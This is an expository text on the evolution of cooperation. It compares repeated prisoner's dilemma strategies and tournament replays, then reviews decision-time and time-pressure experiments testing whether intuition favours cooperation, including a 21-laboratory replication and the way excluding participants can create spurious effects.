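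Axelrod's programs never made a move by mistake, but people sometimes forget a promise or misread a message. In a prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round until player A defects by mistake. The table compares what happens next under tit-for-tat and under another simple rule, win-stay, lose-shift. This rule repeats its last move after a good payoff (4 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1).

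| Round | Tit for tat: A, B | Payoffs | Win-stay, lose-shift: A, B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A's mistake) | defect, cooperate | 4, −1 | defect, cooperate | 4, −1 |
| 2 | cooperate, defect | −1, 4 | defect, defect | 0, 0 |
| 3 | defect, cooperate | 4, −1 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 4 | cooperate, defect | −1, 4 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |

With tit for tat, each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. Together they earn 3 per round instead of 6, an average of 1.5 each.

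Only another mistake can end this pattern. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both return to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting and earn nothing until the next mistake. When both players are equally prone to mistakes, they spend a quarter of a very long game cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting. The average payoff is therefore 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 each. Rarer mistakes delay the drop in payoffs but don't change this long-run average.

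Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the mistake in two rounds. A has earned 4 and defects again, while B has earned −1 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperating. The pair loses 9 points in total, whereas a pair playing tit for tat loses 3 points every round, so win-stay, lose-shift is ahead by the fourth round.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. A player using this rule can also exploit a partner who always cooperates. After one accidental defection, the player earns 4 and so keeps defecting. This helps the player but reduces the joint payoff from 6 to 3 per round.

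This rule does badly against a partner who always defects. Cooperating earns −1, so the player switches to defecting. That earns 0, which also counts as a bad payoff, so the player switches back. The defector therefore exploits the player every other round and averages 2 points per round, while the player averages −0.5. Tit for tat would lose only 1 point to the same partner over the whole game.

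A group of win-stay, lose-shift players can keep out a defector if the benefit of cooperation, *b*, is more than twice its cost, *c*. The players earn *b* − *c* per round with one another, while a defector among them averages *b*/2. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, they earn 3 and the defector earns 2. If *b* were only 1.5, they would earn 0.5 and the defector would earn 0.75.

The stability of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the order of moves. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* confirms that the rule is stable when both players move at the same time, benefits are large and mistakes are rare. The rule is not stable when players take turns, as neighbours exchanging favours often do. Among rules that remember only the last round, those that can sustain cooperation when players take turns have to choose partly at random after both players have defected.

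### Replaying the tournaments with different entrants

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Some programs choose partly at random, so the results varied. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program usually played like tit for tat but could break out of alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it also checked whether its partner seemed random or mostly uncooperative.

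The original entrants suited tit for tat unusually well. They cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many had been designed with tit for tat's earlier victory in mind. Knight and colleagues tried adding every combination of four programs from a collection of 209 to the original group, and tit for tat still won about 75% of the time.

Larger changes did affect the rankings. When all 272 programs competed, tit for tat was not among the top 16. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of any original entry. Eleven of the top 16 had been trained by computer algorithms instead of designed by hand. They cooperated with other strong programs but exploited weak ones.

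Several of the trained programs follow fixed rules during play, because the training algorithm did most of the calculating in advance. The trained programs' success therefore doesn't show that calculating during a game is better than following a rule.

Errors also changed the ranking. When 1% of moves in the original tournament went wrong, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In the larger tournament with 5% errors, one of the original entries came third. Knight and colleagues suggest that some complex programs from Axelrod's time had features that helped little among cooperative, error-free opponents but became valuable in harder conditions.

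Axelrod advised players to avoid envy, never defect first, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not be too clever. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2020) studied 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments and reached partly different conclusions in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*. The successful strategies were a little envious, could be clever, and adjusted to how cooperative the other players were.

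They also describe a 2004 tournament for the 20th anniversary, which a team of programs from Southampton University won by working together. A team can raise one member's score by having the others sacrifice theirs, but this lowers the joint payoff. With Axelrod's points, a program that cooperates while its teammate defects earns 0 and the teammate earns 5, but they could have earned a total of 6 if both had cooperated.

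### Simple rules in unfamiliar one-shot games

Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues explain in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that a simple rule's success depends on how well it fits the situation, so no simple rule is rational or irrational in itself. Researchers call this idea "ecological rationality."

In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) tested ten ways of choosing in one-shot games, where players cannot learn about their partners from earlier rounds. Payoffs were random, and each player had between 2 and 20 options. The players' interests could be aligned, so that outcomes good for one tended to be good for the other, opposed, or unrelated. The probability that a payoff was hidden ranged from zero to 80%, and players estimated hidden payoffs from the visible ones.

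Every rule played 25,000 games against each of the ten rules, including itself, in every type of environment. These are the average payoffs to the player using each rule:

| Rule | How it chooses | Interests aligned | Unrelated | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | best average payoff for oneself | 40.6 | 25.7 | 16.0 |
| Dominance-1 | the same, ignoring options that are never good for the opponent | 40.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 |
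| Level-2 | best reply to Level-1 | 38.5 | 23.3 | 12.4 |
| Level-3 | best reply to Level-2 | 37.3 | 21.6 | 12.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | own part of an equilibrium | 43.1 | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| Social maximum | aims for the highest joint payoff | 44.8 | 20.4 | 3.4 |
| Maxmax | aims for the highest payoff for oneself | 32.2 | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Maxmin | best worst case for oneself | 23.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Equality | aims for the most equal payoffs | 7.4 | 1.4 | −3.6 |
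| Random | chooses at random | 7.3 | 0.9 | −4.3 |

Level-1 and Dominance-1 did best when the players' interests were unrelated or opposed, even though Level-1 ignores the opponent's payoffs. Reasoning further about the opponent did not help on average, because many opponents did not reason the way Level-2 and Level-3 assume. When interests were aligned, the social maximum rule did best, especially when many payoffs were hidden.

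The equilibrium rule was at a disadvantage because it chose at random in games that have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks one option. Such games made up 93% of the largest games with opposed interests. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig excluded them, the equilibrium rule joined the top group on average payoff.

Scoring each rule against the opponent that was worst for it also changed the rankings. With aligned interests, the social maximum rule earned 10.7, compared with 25.0 for Level-1. With opposed interests, Level-1 fell to −23.5, and the cautious maxmin rule did best with 3.8.

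All these scores count only the player's own payoff, so a rule can score high without being good for both players. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, a Level-1 player defects because it expects an average payoff of 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating. A social maximum player cooperates because mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff. Two Level-1 players earn nothing, while two social maximum players earn 3 each. When a Level-1 player meets a social maximum player, the Level-1 player earns 4 and the social maximum player loses 1.

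## Decision times and accounts of real acts

Researchers can read a tournament program's code to see whether it follows a fixed rule or makes forecasts. But they have to infer how people decide, and the easiest evidence to collect is how long a decision takes.

Rand, Greene and Nowak began with decision times in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In study 1, 212 people played a one-shot public goods game online, in groups of four and with no time limit. The faster half contributed more than the slower half and, because the pot was doubled, added more to the joint payoff. In studies 2 to 5, the researchers reanalysed data from earlier laboratory experiments and again found that faster players contributed more.

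The researchers took this as a sign that intuition favours cooperation. Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich found the opposite pattern in *Giving is a question of time*, a study of more than 3,400 people from the general population who decided online whether to contribute to a real public good. Contributors took 40% longer to decide on average, and Lohse and colleagues linked contributing with deliberation.

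Both conclusions assume that fast decisions are intuitive and slow ones are deliberate, which is not reliably true. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reviews the idea that generous people take longer simply because they read the other players' payoffs as well as their own.

### Strong preferences and mixed feelings

People choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so the payoffs of a game can determine which choice looks fast. Giving will look fast if an experiment makes it attractive to most players, because many of the easy decisions will then be decisions to give, while keeping the money will look fast if giving is expensive and does little good. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed that changing the payoffs could produce either result.

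Their 175 players in Zurich each made three decisions in four-player public goods games, with 40 units to keep or contribute. Each contributed unit returned 0.5 units to every player in one game, as in the 2012 study, and 0.3 or 0.9 units in the other two. The last two columns below, calculated from the published averages, show how many units a typical player's contribution added to the joint payoff.

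| Return to each player per unit | Faster half contributed | Slower half contributed | Added by a faster player | Added by a slower player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% | 17 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% | 73 | 60 |

So slower players gave more to the group when giving was expensive, and faster players gave more when it was cheap. In the middle game, the difference was in the opposite direction from the 2012 result but small enough to be due to chance. Krajbich and colleagues point out that players in the 2012 study gave slightly more than half of their money on average, while theirs gave 47%. Giving was therefore slightly more popular than keeping in the 2012 study, but slightly less popular in theirs.

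They also examined a dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with another. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. Participants chose selfishly 64% of the time, and those who did so most often took longest over a generous choice. People who chose each option about equally often were about equally fast at both. When the researchers estimated how much each person valued the other's money and compared choices with equally strong preferences, the difference in speed disappeared, so the faster selfish choices need not mean that people's first impulse is selfish.

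Players in a public goods game can also compromise by giving part of their money. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, found that intermediate contributions took longer than very selfish or very generous ones, so a graph of decision time against contribution looks like an upside-down U. If few players in a sample keep everything, the data come mostly from the right side of the U, where people who give more decide faster. In a sample with few full contributors, people who give more seem to decide more slowly.

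Evans and colleagues attribute the slow decisions to conflict between wanting money and wanting to help. When they increased this conflict experimentally, people took longer and chose more intermediate amounts. They still kept the idea that intuition favours cooperation. In their last two studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised contributions without making people feel less conflicted.

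### Fast mistakes

In the ordinary public goods game, the most profitable contribution is zero, so a player who misreads the payoffs can only err by giving something, which looks like generosity. If careless players also decide quickly, quick players will seem generous.

Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games that make mistakes visible. Each of four players had $10 to contribute in whole dollars. A player earned the most by giving $3 in the "Low" game and $7 in the "High" game, while the group earned the most when everyone gave $9. Giving less than $3 in the Low game, or less than $7 in the High game, left both the player and the other three worse off, so neither a selfish nor a generous person had a reason to do it.

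Suppose a fifth of the players choose an amount at random, averaging $5, and everyone else chooses the most profitable amount, which is $3 in the Low game and $7 in the High game. The average contribution is then $3.40 in the Low game and $6.60 in the High game. If the random choosers are also the fastest, faster players will give more on average than slower ones in the Low game and less in the High game.

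The 160 participants had no time limit. In the Low game, slower players contributed less, as in the 2012 studies, and each additional minute of decision time was associated with a contribution $1.14 lower. In the High game, each additional minute was associated with a contribution 96 cents higher. Fast players gave about the same amount in both games, while slow players adjusted their contributions to the game. When participants played ten more rounds, average contributions moved quickly towards the most profitable amount, from above in the Low game and from below in the High game. Learning would produce this pattern if the early deviations from that amount were mistakes.

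Strong preferences do not easily explain the High game. Giving $7 there benefits the giver as well as the group, so large contributions should have been easy and fast. The conflict with the Zurich results may have arisen because Krajbich and colleagues excluded 29 of their 204 recruits for failing questions about the payoffs, which probably removed many of the people who made mistakes.

The payoff tables in the Low and High games were also harder to read than those of an ordinary public goods game, and half the participants took more than 40 seconds to decide. But Recalde and colleagues found the same reversal, with fast players giving less than slow ones, in a simpler game where giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Forcing people to decide quickly or slowly produced similar results.

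In the Low game, someone who gives $6 by mistake loses money but raises the joint payoff. In the High game, the same mistake costs all four players money. A fast decision that benefits the group in an ordinary public goods game may therefore be a mistake rather than the result of a cooperative habit or a wish to help.

### The drift diffusion model

Average decision times reflect several influences, which the drift diffusion model is designed to separate. Researchers have mostly used the model for visual tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. When applied to cooperation, it represents a decision as a marker on a track, with "cooperate" at one end and "defect" at the other. The marker moves in small random steps, and when it reaches an end, the person makes that choice.

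The starting point, *z*, is the marker's position before any evidence comes in, on a scale from 0 at the defect end to 1 at the cooperate end. The drift, *v*, is a steady pull towards one end and is stronger when the evidence clearly favours one option. The threshold, *a*, is the length of the track, which is greater for cautious people because they want more evidence. The model also includes a little time for seeing the screen and pressing a button.

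When there is no drift, the chance of cooperating is *z*. When the start is in the middle, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−*av*)). The table applies the model to two imaginary populations, both with *a* = 5. In one, everyone starts slightly closer to cooperating (*z* = 0.6) and has no drift. In the other, everyone starts in the middle, but half have a strong drift towards cooperating (*v* = 0.4) and half have a weak drift towards defecting (*v* = −0.1).

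| Population | Share who cooperate | Average time to cooperate | Average time to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start closer to cooperating | 60% | 5.3 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Start in the middle, with different drifts | 63% | 5.2 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Cooperation is faster in both populations, but only the people in the top row lean towards it before they consider the evidence. In the bottom row, it is faster because the people who prefer it have stronger preferences. Researchers tell such cases apart by fitting the model to the full range of decision times, not only to the averages.

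Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, did this for two experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In Madrid, 169 students sat on a virtual grid and made one choice per round that applied to all eight neighbours, for 165 rounds. In Brussels, fixed pairs played 100 rounds. (Gallotti and Grujić give the number of Brussels players as 16 in one place and 18 in another.) In the Madrid game, two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and all other outcomes paid nothing. A player facing a defector therefore earned nothing either way, whereas in the standard game defecting would have paid more.

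About 60% of players cooperated in the first round of both experiments. The fitted starting point was between 0.55 and 0.6, leaning towards cooperation, and the drift was close to zero because players had no evidence about one another yet. The drift then grew in opposite directions in the two experiments. The Brussels pairs reached almost full cooperation after about 70 rounds, while cooperation in Madrid fell to about 20%. The starting point moved the same way as the drift, but in Madrid it returned to its original value after each pause between phases.

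Gallotti and Grujić interpret the starting point as intuition and the drift as rational deliberation. They estimate that deliberation dominated from about round 20 in Madrid and round 50 in Brussels. On this reading, deliberation brought the Brussels pairs close to the highest joint payoff but lost the Madrid pairs most of their joint earnings. Under the Madrid payoffs, a pair choosing independently would earn about 10 of a possible 14 cents per round at 60% cooperation and about 4 cents at 20%.

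But drift also measures strength of preference, as Gallotti and Grujić acknowledge, so a strong drift need not mean careful thought. After 50 rounds with the same partner, a quick, confident choice could just as well be a new habit. The evidence for a cooperative first impulse is also thin, because it depends on the opening rounds. With no drift, the starting point equals the share of people who cooperate, so much of the estimate just reflects the observed cooperation rate of about 60%. Those players may have cooperated because they expected others to.

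Decision times also depended on how other players behaved. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* combines four studies of repeated games. In the first round, cooperating was faster than defecting. In later rounds, it was faster only for players whose partners had mostly cooperated in the previous round, while defecting was faster for those whose partners had mostly defected.

### Differences between people

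If quick choices reveal what a person already prefers, the link between decision time and generosity should depend on those preferences. Yamagishi and colleagues (2017) found this in economic games. Longer decision times went with less generosity among people with prosocial preferences, who value what others receive, and with more generosity among people with selfish preferences.

D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, looked for a similar split between people who often imagine how things look to others and people who seldom do. They recruited 652 participants in Venice and had decision times for 525 of them. Each participant chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four people:

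| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person choosing | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Second person | 51 | 45 | 42 |
| Third person | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Fourth person | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The researchers scored options A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, with C the most generous. A questionnaire measured perspective taking, the tendency to adopt other people's points of view. Among people one standard deviation above the average on this measure, each additional ten seconds of decision time was associated with a score 0.040 lower. Among people one standard deviation below the average, it was associated with a score 0.047 higher, but that estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant.

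D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who readily imagine others' outcomes think of those first and notice their own cost later, while other people do the reverse. A second questionnaire measure, empathic concern (sympathy for others), complicates this because it showed the opposite pattern, with the most sympathetic people being more generous when they took longer. The analysis that the researchers registered before looking at the data used scores on a test of general reflectiveness, which showed no such pattern with perspective taking. They added decision time afterwards.

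The effects are also small. Among people high in perspective taking, those who took 16 seconds longer to decide, a typical difference in this sample, scored about 0.065 lower on the three-point scale. The recorded times cover only the final page, which participants reached after seeing the options in the instructions and answering questions about them. Choosing C over A cost just 18 euro cents, and only if the computer picked that participant's choice to count. Every option totals 96 points, so the experiment measures willingness to share and cannot show whether fast or slow choices raise the joint payoff.

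### Rescuers and a misdirected email

Outside the laboratory, people who help others may risk far more than a few cents. The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone whose safety is not their responsibility. Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, searched news reports for interviews with medal recipients and found 51 who described how they had decided to act. A student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

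Online participants rated the rescuers' statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow), and the average was 2.6. For comparison, they rated other people's descriptions of times when intuition had served them well, which averaged 2.8, and of times when careful reasoning had, which averaged 6.2. A word-counting program found language about holding back in about 14% of the rescuers' statements and in 40% of the descriptions of careful reasoning.

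Rand and Epstein tested whether rescuers might describe their actions as instinctive only because they had no time to think. They asked another group to read descriptions of the emergencies and estimate how long each rescuer had to act. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute, and the rescuers' statements from these cases still sounded intuitive. The estimates are rough because the people making them had read only a short summary of each event.

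The greater difficulty is that these accounts are memories of frightening events, told to reporters. A rescuer may forget a moment of hesitation, leave it out, or say out of modesty that he simply acted. One man who was stabbed while stopping an attack in a bakery recalled thinking that the attacker could kill him too, yet he said he acted on instinct. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that people's accounts may not match what they were thinking at the time, and that those who gave interviews may differ from those who did not.

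The medals are also limited evidence about first impulses because the Commission honours people who acted, so the sample has no bystanders. Some bystanders may have stayed back on instinct, and others may have decided against helping after thinking about it. Even if every recipient acted on impulse, most people's first impulse could still be to protect themselves.

Rand and Epstein count most of the rescues as cooperation because the victim's expected gain was greater than the rescuer's expected loss. By that standard, an attempt improves the joint outcome if it raises the victim's chance of survival by more than it lowers the rescuer's. An impulsive rescuer can easily misjudge this, for example by jumping into a river where both then drown. The statements come only from rescuers who survived, so they over-represent impulses that turned out well.

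Grehl and Tutić (2022) avoided some of these problems in *Intuition, reflection, and prosociality* by observing people who did not know they were in a study. The researchers sent them an email that seemed meant for someone else and offered a chance to make money. Recipients could report the mistake or try to profit from it. A laboratory experiment six months earlier had measured all the recipients' prosocial attitudes and general tendency to rely on intuition. In a follow-up survey, they rated how intuitively they had decided about the email.

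People who said they had decided intuitively behaved more prosocially, but this link was no longer significant once the analysis allowed it to vary with people's attitudes. The link was stronger among people with prosocial attitudes, whether the researchers measured intuition with the survey answers or with the earlier measure of general intuitiveness. As with decision times, intuition seems to have brought out the values people already had.

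Because the researchers chose who received the email, they could observe honest behaviour and also selfish behaviour, which the medal records leave out. But everyone in the study had once volunteered for a laboratory experiment, and such volunteers may be more helpful than most people. The ratings of how intuitively people had decided also came after the event. Someone who reported the mistake may like to remember doing so without hesitation, while someone who tried to profit from it may prefer to remember the choice as difficult. The earlier measure of intuitiveness avoids this bias, but it describes how people usually decide, not how they decided about the email.

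## Experiments that force people to decide fast or slowly

People who decide quickly may differ in other ways from people who decide slowly. To test whether speed itself affects generosity, an experimenter therefore has to choose at random who must hurry and who must wait. Each group then contains roughly the same mix of generous and selfish people, so if one group gives clearly more, the time rule is the likely cause.

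Rand, Greene and Nowak made people decide quickly or slowly in studies 6 and 7 of *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. Study 6 had 680 online participants with 40 cents each, and study 7 had 211 college students in a laboratory with $4 each. Everyone played the four-player public goods game once. They read the instructions at their own pace and then saw a decision screen, where half had to choose within ten seconds and the other half had to think for at least ten seconds.

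Hurried participants gave more on average in both studies, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. The difference in study 7 was 15.31 percentage points of the endowment, which adds about $2.45 to the joint payoff of a group of four.

These averages leave out everyone who broke the time rule, including about half of the participants who had to hurry, because they took longer than ten seconds. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, recalculated study 7 with everybody included. The hurried students gave 49.4% of their money and the others gave 40.8%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −1.84 to 19.00. With everybody included, neither study had a statistically significant effect by itself, although the two combined did.

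### Early attempts to repeat the result

*Intuition and cooperation reconsidered* (Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries. None confirmed the original finding, and the researchers concluded that the exclusions had produced it.

In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website for small paid tasks that also supplied the participants in study 6. Besides decision time, their first experiment varied whether participants knew what the other three players had contributed, and whether those players were people or computers that picked their contributions at random. They expected hurrying to raise contributions only when the other players were human, because habits learned from dealing with people should not apply to computers.

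The table gives average contributions, in cents out of a possible 40, for people who kept to the time rule. The last three rows come from follow-up experiments, in which all the other players were human and their contributions were unknown.

| Experiment | Within ten seconds | After waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1: people, contributions unknown | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| 1: people, contributions known | 21.0 | 22.1 |
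| 1: computers, contributions unknown | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| 1: computers, contributions known | 22.1 | 18.4 |
| 2a: original instructions | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2b: the same, with a slider | 22.7 | 24.6 |
| 2c: the same, and participants time their own wait | 24.7 | 22.3 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In experiment 1, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester had explained the payoff rule and worked through an example, which might have led everyone to reason. So they returned to the original instructions in experiment 2a, then to the original slider in 2b, and finally let participants time their own wait in 2c, as Rand, Greene and Nowak had done. The effect did not appear in any of these experiments, or in a fifth with people who were new to such games.

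Participants also gave about as much to the computers as to other people. Nobody else benefits from money given to a computer, so some of the giving in this game cannot be explained by a wish to help others. It may come from habit or misunderstanding.

Experiments 2a, 2b and 2c had between 88 and 96 usable participants each, too few for any one of them to rule out an effect as large as the one in study 7. In the three combined, the hurried groups gave about half a percentage point more, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. That result is hard to reconcile with a true effect of 15 points but compatible with one of eight or nine.

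Some follow-ups did find an effect. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) reports one in a public goods game presented as a competition. By 2015 the results were mixed enough that a journal organised a much larger test.

### The 21-laboratory replication

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen proposed repeating study 7 in many laboratories at once. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the plan. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries completed the study with 3,596 participants, all aged 18 to 34 and mostly students. Each laboratory registered its plan before collecting data, and all used the same computer script, translated where necessary.

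Participants usually took part in sessions of 12 or more, so nobody could tell which three others in the room were in their group. The instructions stated that a player loses money by contributing. On the next screen, participants set their contribution with a slider. The hurried group saw a clock counting down from ten, and the other group saw one counting up. The 2012 experiment had no clocks, but Rand had suggested adding them after using them in later studies.

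Time pressure sped people up, but 65.9% of the hurried participants still missed the ten-second limit, even with a clock in front of them. In the group that had to wait, 7.5% answered too early. Compliance with the limit was worst in the Indian laboratory, where eight of 88 hurried participants answered in time and the average decision took 41 seconds. In the other laboratories, hurried participants averaged between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds, and those who had to wait averaged between 22 and 34.

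Bouwmeester and colleagues chose in advance to use an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by assigned group, whether or not they followed the time rule. They also repeated the compliant-only analysis from 2012, which includes only the people who followed the rule. A positive number in the table means that the hurried group gave more.

| Who is in the comparison | Participants | Difference in percentage points |
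|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Only people new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Only people who understood the game | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Only people who kept to the time rule | 2,276 | 10.37 |
| Only people who meet all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

For all participants together, the confidence interval for the effect of time pressure ran from −2.60 to 1.86 points. For a group of four, that corresponds to a change in joint payoff between a loss of 42 cents and a gain of 30 cents, with a best estimate of a 6-cent loss. Results from individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, about as much variation as chance would produce, so there is little sign that the time limit's effect differed between countries.

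Anyone who looked only at the compliant participants would have called the replication a success. Its meaning depends on which comparison to believe.

### How exclusions can create a difference

Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 50%, and a time limit changes nobody's contribution. An experimenter splits these people at random into two groups and tells one group to decide within ten seconds. Both groups give 60% on average, because both contain the same mix of fast and slow people.

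Now the experimenter drops everyone who broke the time rule. In the hurried group, the slow people missed the limit, so only the fast ones remain, and they gave 70%. In the waiting group, the fast people waited as instructed, so everyone remains and the average is still 60%. The groups now differ by ten percentage points, even though the limit didn't change how much anyone gave.

The false difference equals the share of the hurried group that misses the limit multiplied by the gap in giving between fast and slow people. Here that is one half times 20, or 10. In the replication, about two-thirds missed the limit, so a gap of 16 points between those who met it and those who missed it is enough to produce the whole difference found when only compliant participants are counted.

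Gaps that large or larger did occur in some laboratories. The figures below are average contributions as a percentage of the endowment. The figures for the late participants are calculated from the published averages.

| Laboratory | Hurried: everyone | Hurried: in time | Hurried: late | Waiting: everyone | Waiting: kept to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 64 | 87 | 58 | 65 | 64 |
| Denmark | 54 | 73 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
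| Spain | 44 | 45 | 44 | 50 | 50 |

In Denmark, the whole hurried group gave about seven points less than the waiting group. Without the late participants, it appears to have given 13 points more. In Spain, late and punctual participants gave almost the same amount, so dropping the late ones barely changed the result.

The bias can also favour selfishness. Krajbich and colleagues found in Zurich that slower players give more when giving is expensive. In such a game, the same exclusions would remove generous people from the hurried group, so time pressure would seem to make people more selfish.

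### How counting everyone can hide a difference

An intent-to-treat analysis keeps the random assignment intact, but people who ignore the time limit dilute the measured effect of hurrying. If nobody obeys the limit, the two groups give the same amount, even if hurrying would have changed how much people gave.

Rand relied on this in a published reply. Rand was glad that the compliant participants had behaved as they did in 2012, according to *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, a release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. Rand also conceded that the result for all participants "does raise important questions about the existence of a causal effect". Rand thought the data fitted either a real effect or selection, and the reply included further analyses that favoured a real effect.

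The time limit raised the share of people who decided within ten seconds from 7.5% to 34.1%, an increase of 26.6 percentage points. If deciding within ten seconds made a person give six points more, and the limit had no other influence, the hurried group's average would rise by only about 1.6 points (0.266 × 6), which is inside the replication's confidence interval. By this rough calculation, a real effect of up to about seven points on the people who sped up could have gone unnoticed.

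But under the same assumption, the 10.37-point difference could not all be a real effect. An effect that large would have raised the hurried group's average by about 2.8 points, and the interval extends only to 1.86. The effect could be that large only if the time limit also made the late participants give less, cancelling out the gain. Bouwmeester and colleagues consider this possibility and point out that, under the social heuristics hypothesis, it would require people who missed the limit to have deliberated more than those the experimenters told to deliberate.

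The decision times make that unlikely, because even the late participants had much less time to think than the waiting groups. Late participants took about 17 seconds on average in both the French and the Danish laboratories, while the waiting groups took 34 seconds in France and 27 in Denmark. Selection is the simpler explanation for most of the gap, though a modest real effect remains possible.

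### Getting people to keep to the limit

An experiment in which nearly everyone kept to the time limits would resolve this argument, because both analyses would then give the same answer, but this has been hard to arrange. In *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019), a later experiment on trust, only 26% of participants told to hurry decided within the limit.

Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, got most participants to keep to the time rules by making two changes. Participants practised with the slider before the game, so the hurried group did not lose part of their ten seconds learning to use it. The experimenters also warned participants that they would forfeit any earnings from the game if they answered outside the time rule. The warning stayed on the screen for a fixed 15 seconds, long enough to read but too short for much planning.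 About 90% of the hurried group and 93% of the waiting group kept to the rule. The hurried group took 6.9 seconds on average to decide, and the waiting group took 32.9.

The 935 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, played the usual four-player game online with 40 pence each. Each participant saw one of three sets of instructions. The short version, about 200 words, was nearly the same as in study 6. The long version had 730 words, with formulas and worked calculations in the style that economists prefer. The third replaced the calculations with an on-screen calculator that participants could try. Isler, Maule and Starmer expected the long version to make everyone think in a calculating way, so that the time limit would have little effect.

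| Instructions | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.44 | −0.22 to 15.10 |
| Long | −0.49 | −7.93 to 6.95 |
| Calculator | 4.75 | −2.81 to 12.32 |

These figures include all participants, whether or not they complied with the time limit. With the short instructions, the difference among only those who complied was almost the same, at 7.12 points, so the dispute over exclusions does not affect this result. A difference of 7.44 points equals 3 pence per player, which raises a four-person group's joint payoff by about 12 pence from a base of £1.60.

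Isler, Maule and Starmer describe their result as the first independent evidence from a time-pressure experiment that people cooperate by intuition. By their count, researchers unconnected with Rand's group had run 12 earlier time-limit studies of social dilemmas, and none had found a positive effect of time pressure on cooperation.

The result is less firm than that description suggests. The short-instruction result is significant in a test that compares the ranking of contributions (*p* = 0.025), but the confidence interval for the difference in averages just includes zero. The researchers pooled the short and calculator versions, which gives a clearer difference of 6.09 points. Adding the long version lowers the estimate to about 4 points, and the interval again just includes zero. The difference between short and long instructions, which matters a good deal to the researchers' explanation,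 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Three years later, the same first author reported a result in the opposite direction. In the second study of their 2021 paper, Isler and colleagues cut the limit to five seconds for about 1,600 participants, who had ten tokens each. The hurried group gave 6.20 tokens and the waiting group 6.50, which slightly favours the self-control account. This difference of three percentage points was only just significant (*p* = 0.043), much like the positive result in 2018. Hurried decisions took 5.2 seconds on average, so some people still missed the limit.

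Together with the near-zero result from 21 laboratories, these two experiments suggest that giving people a few seconds more or less to decide changes average contributions by a few percentage points at most, and not reliably in one direction. Kvarven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from pooled data.

### When the clock starts

Myrseth and Wollbrant reexamined the data from 2012 and a 2014 follow-up and found that the vast majority of responses took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. They argue that a decision can be faster than another and still be too slow to call intuitive.

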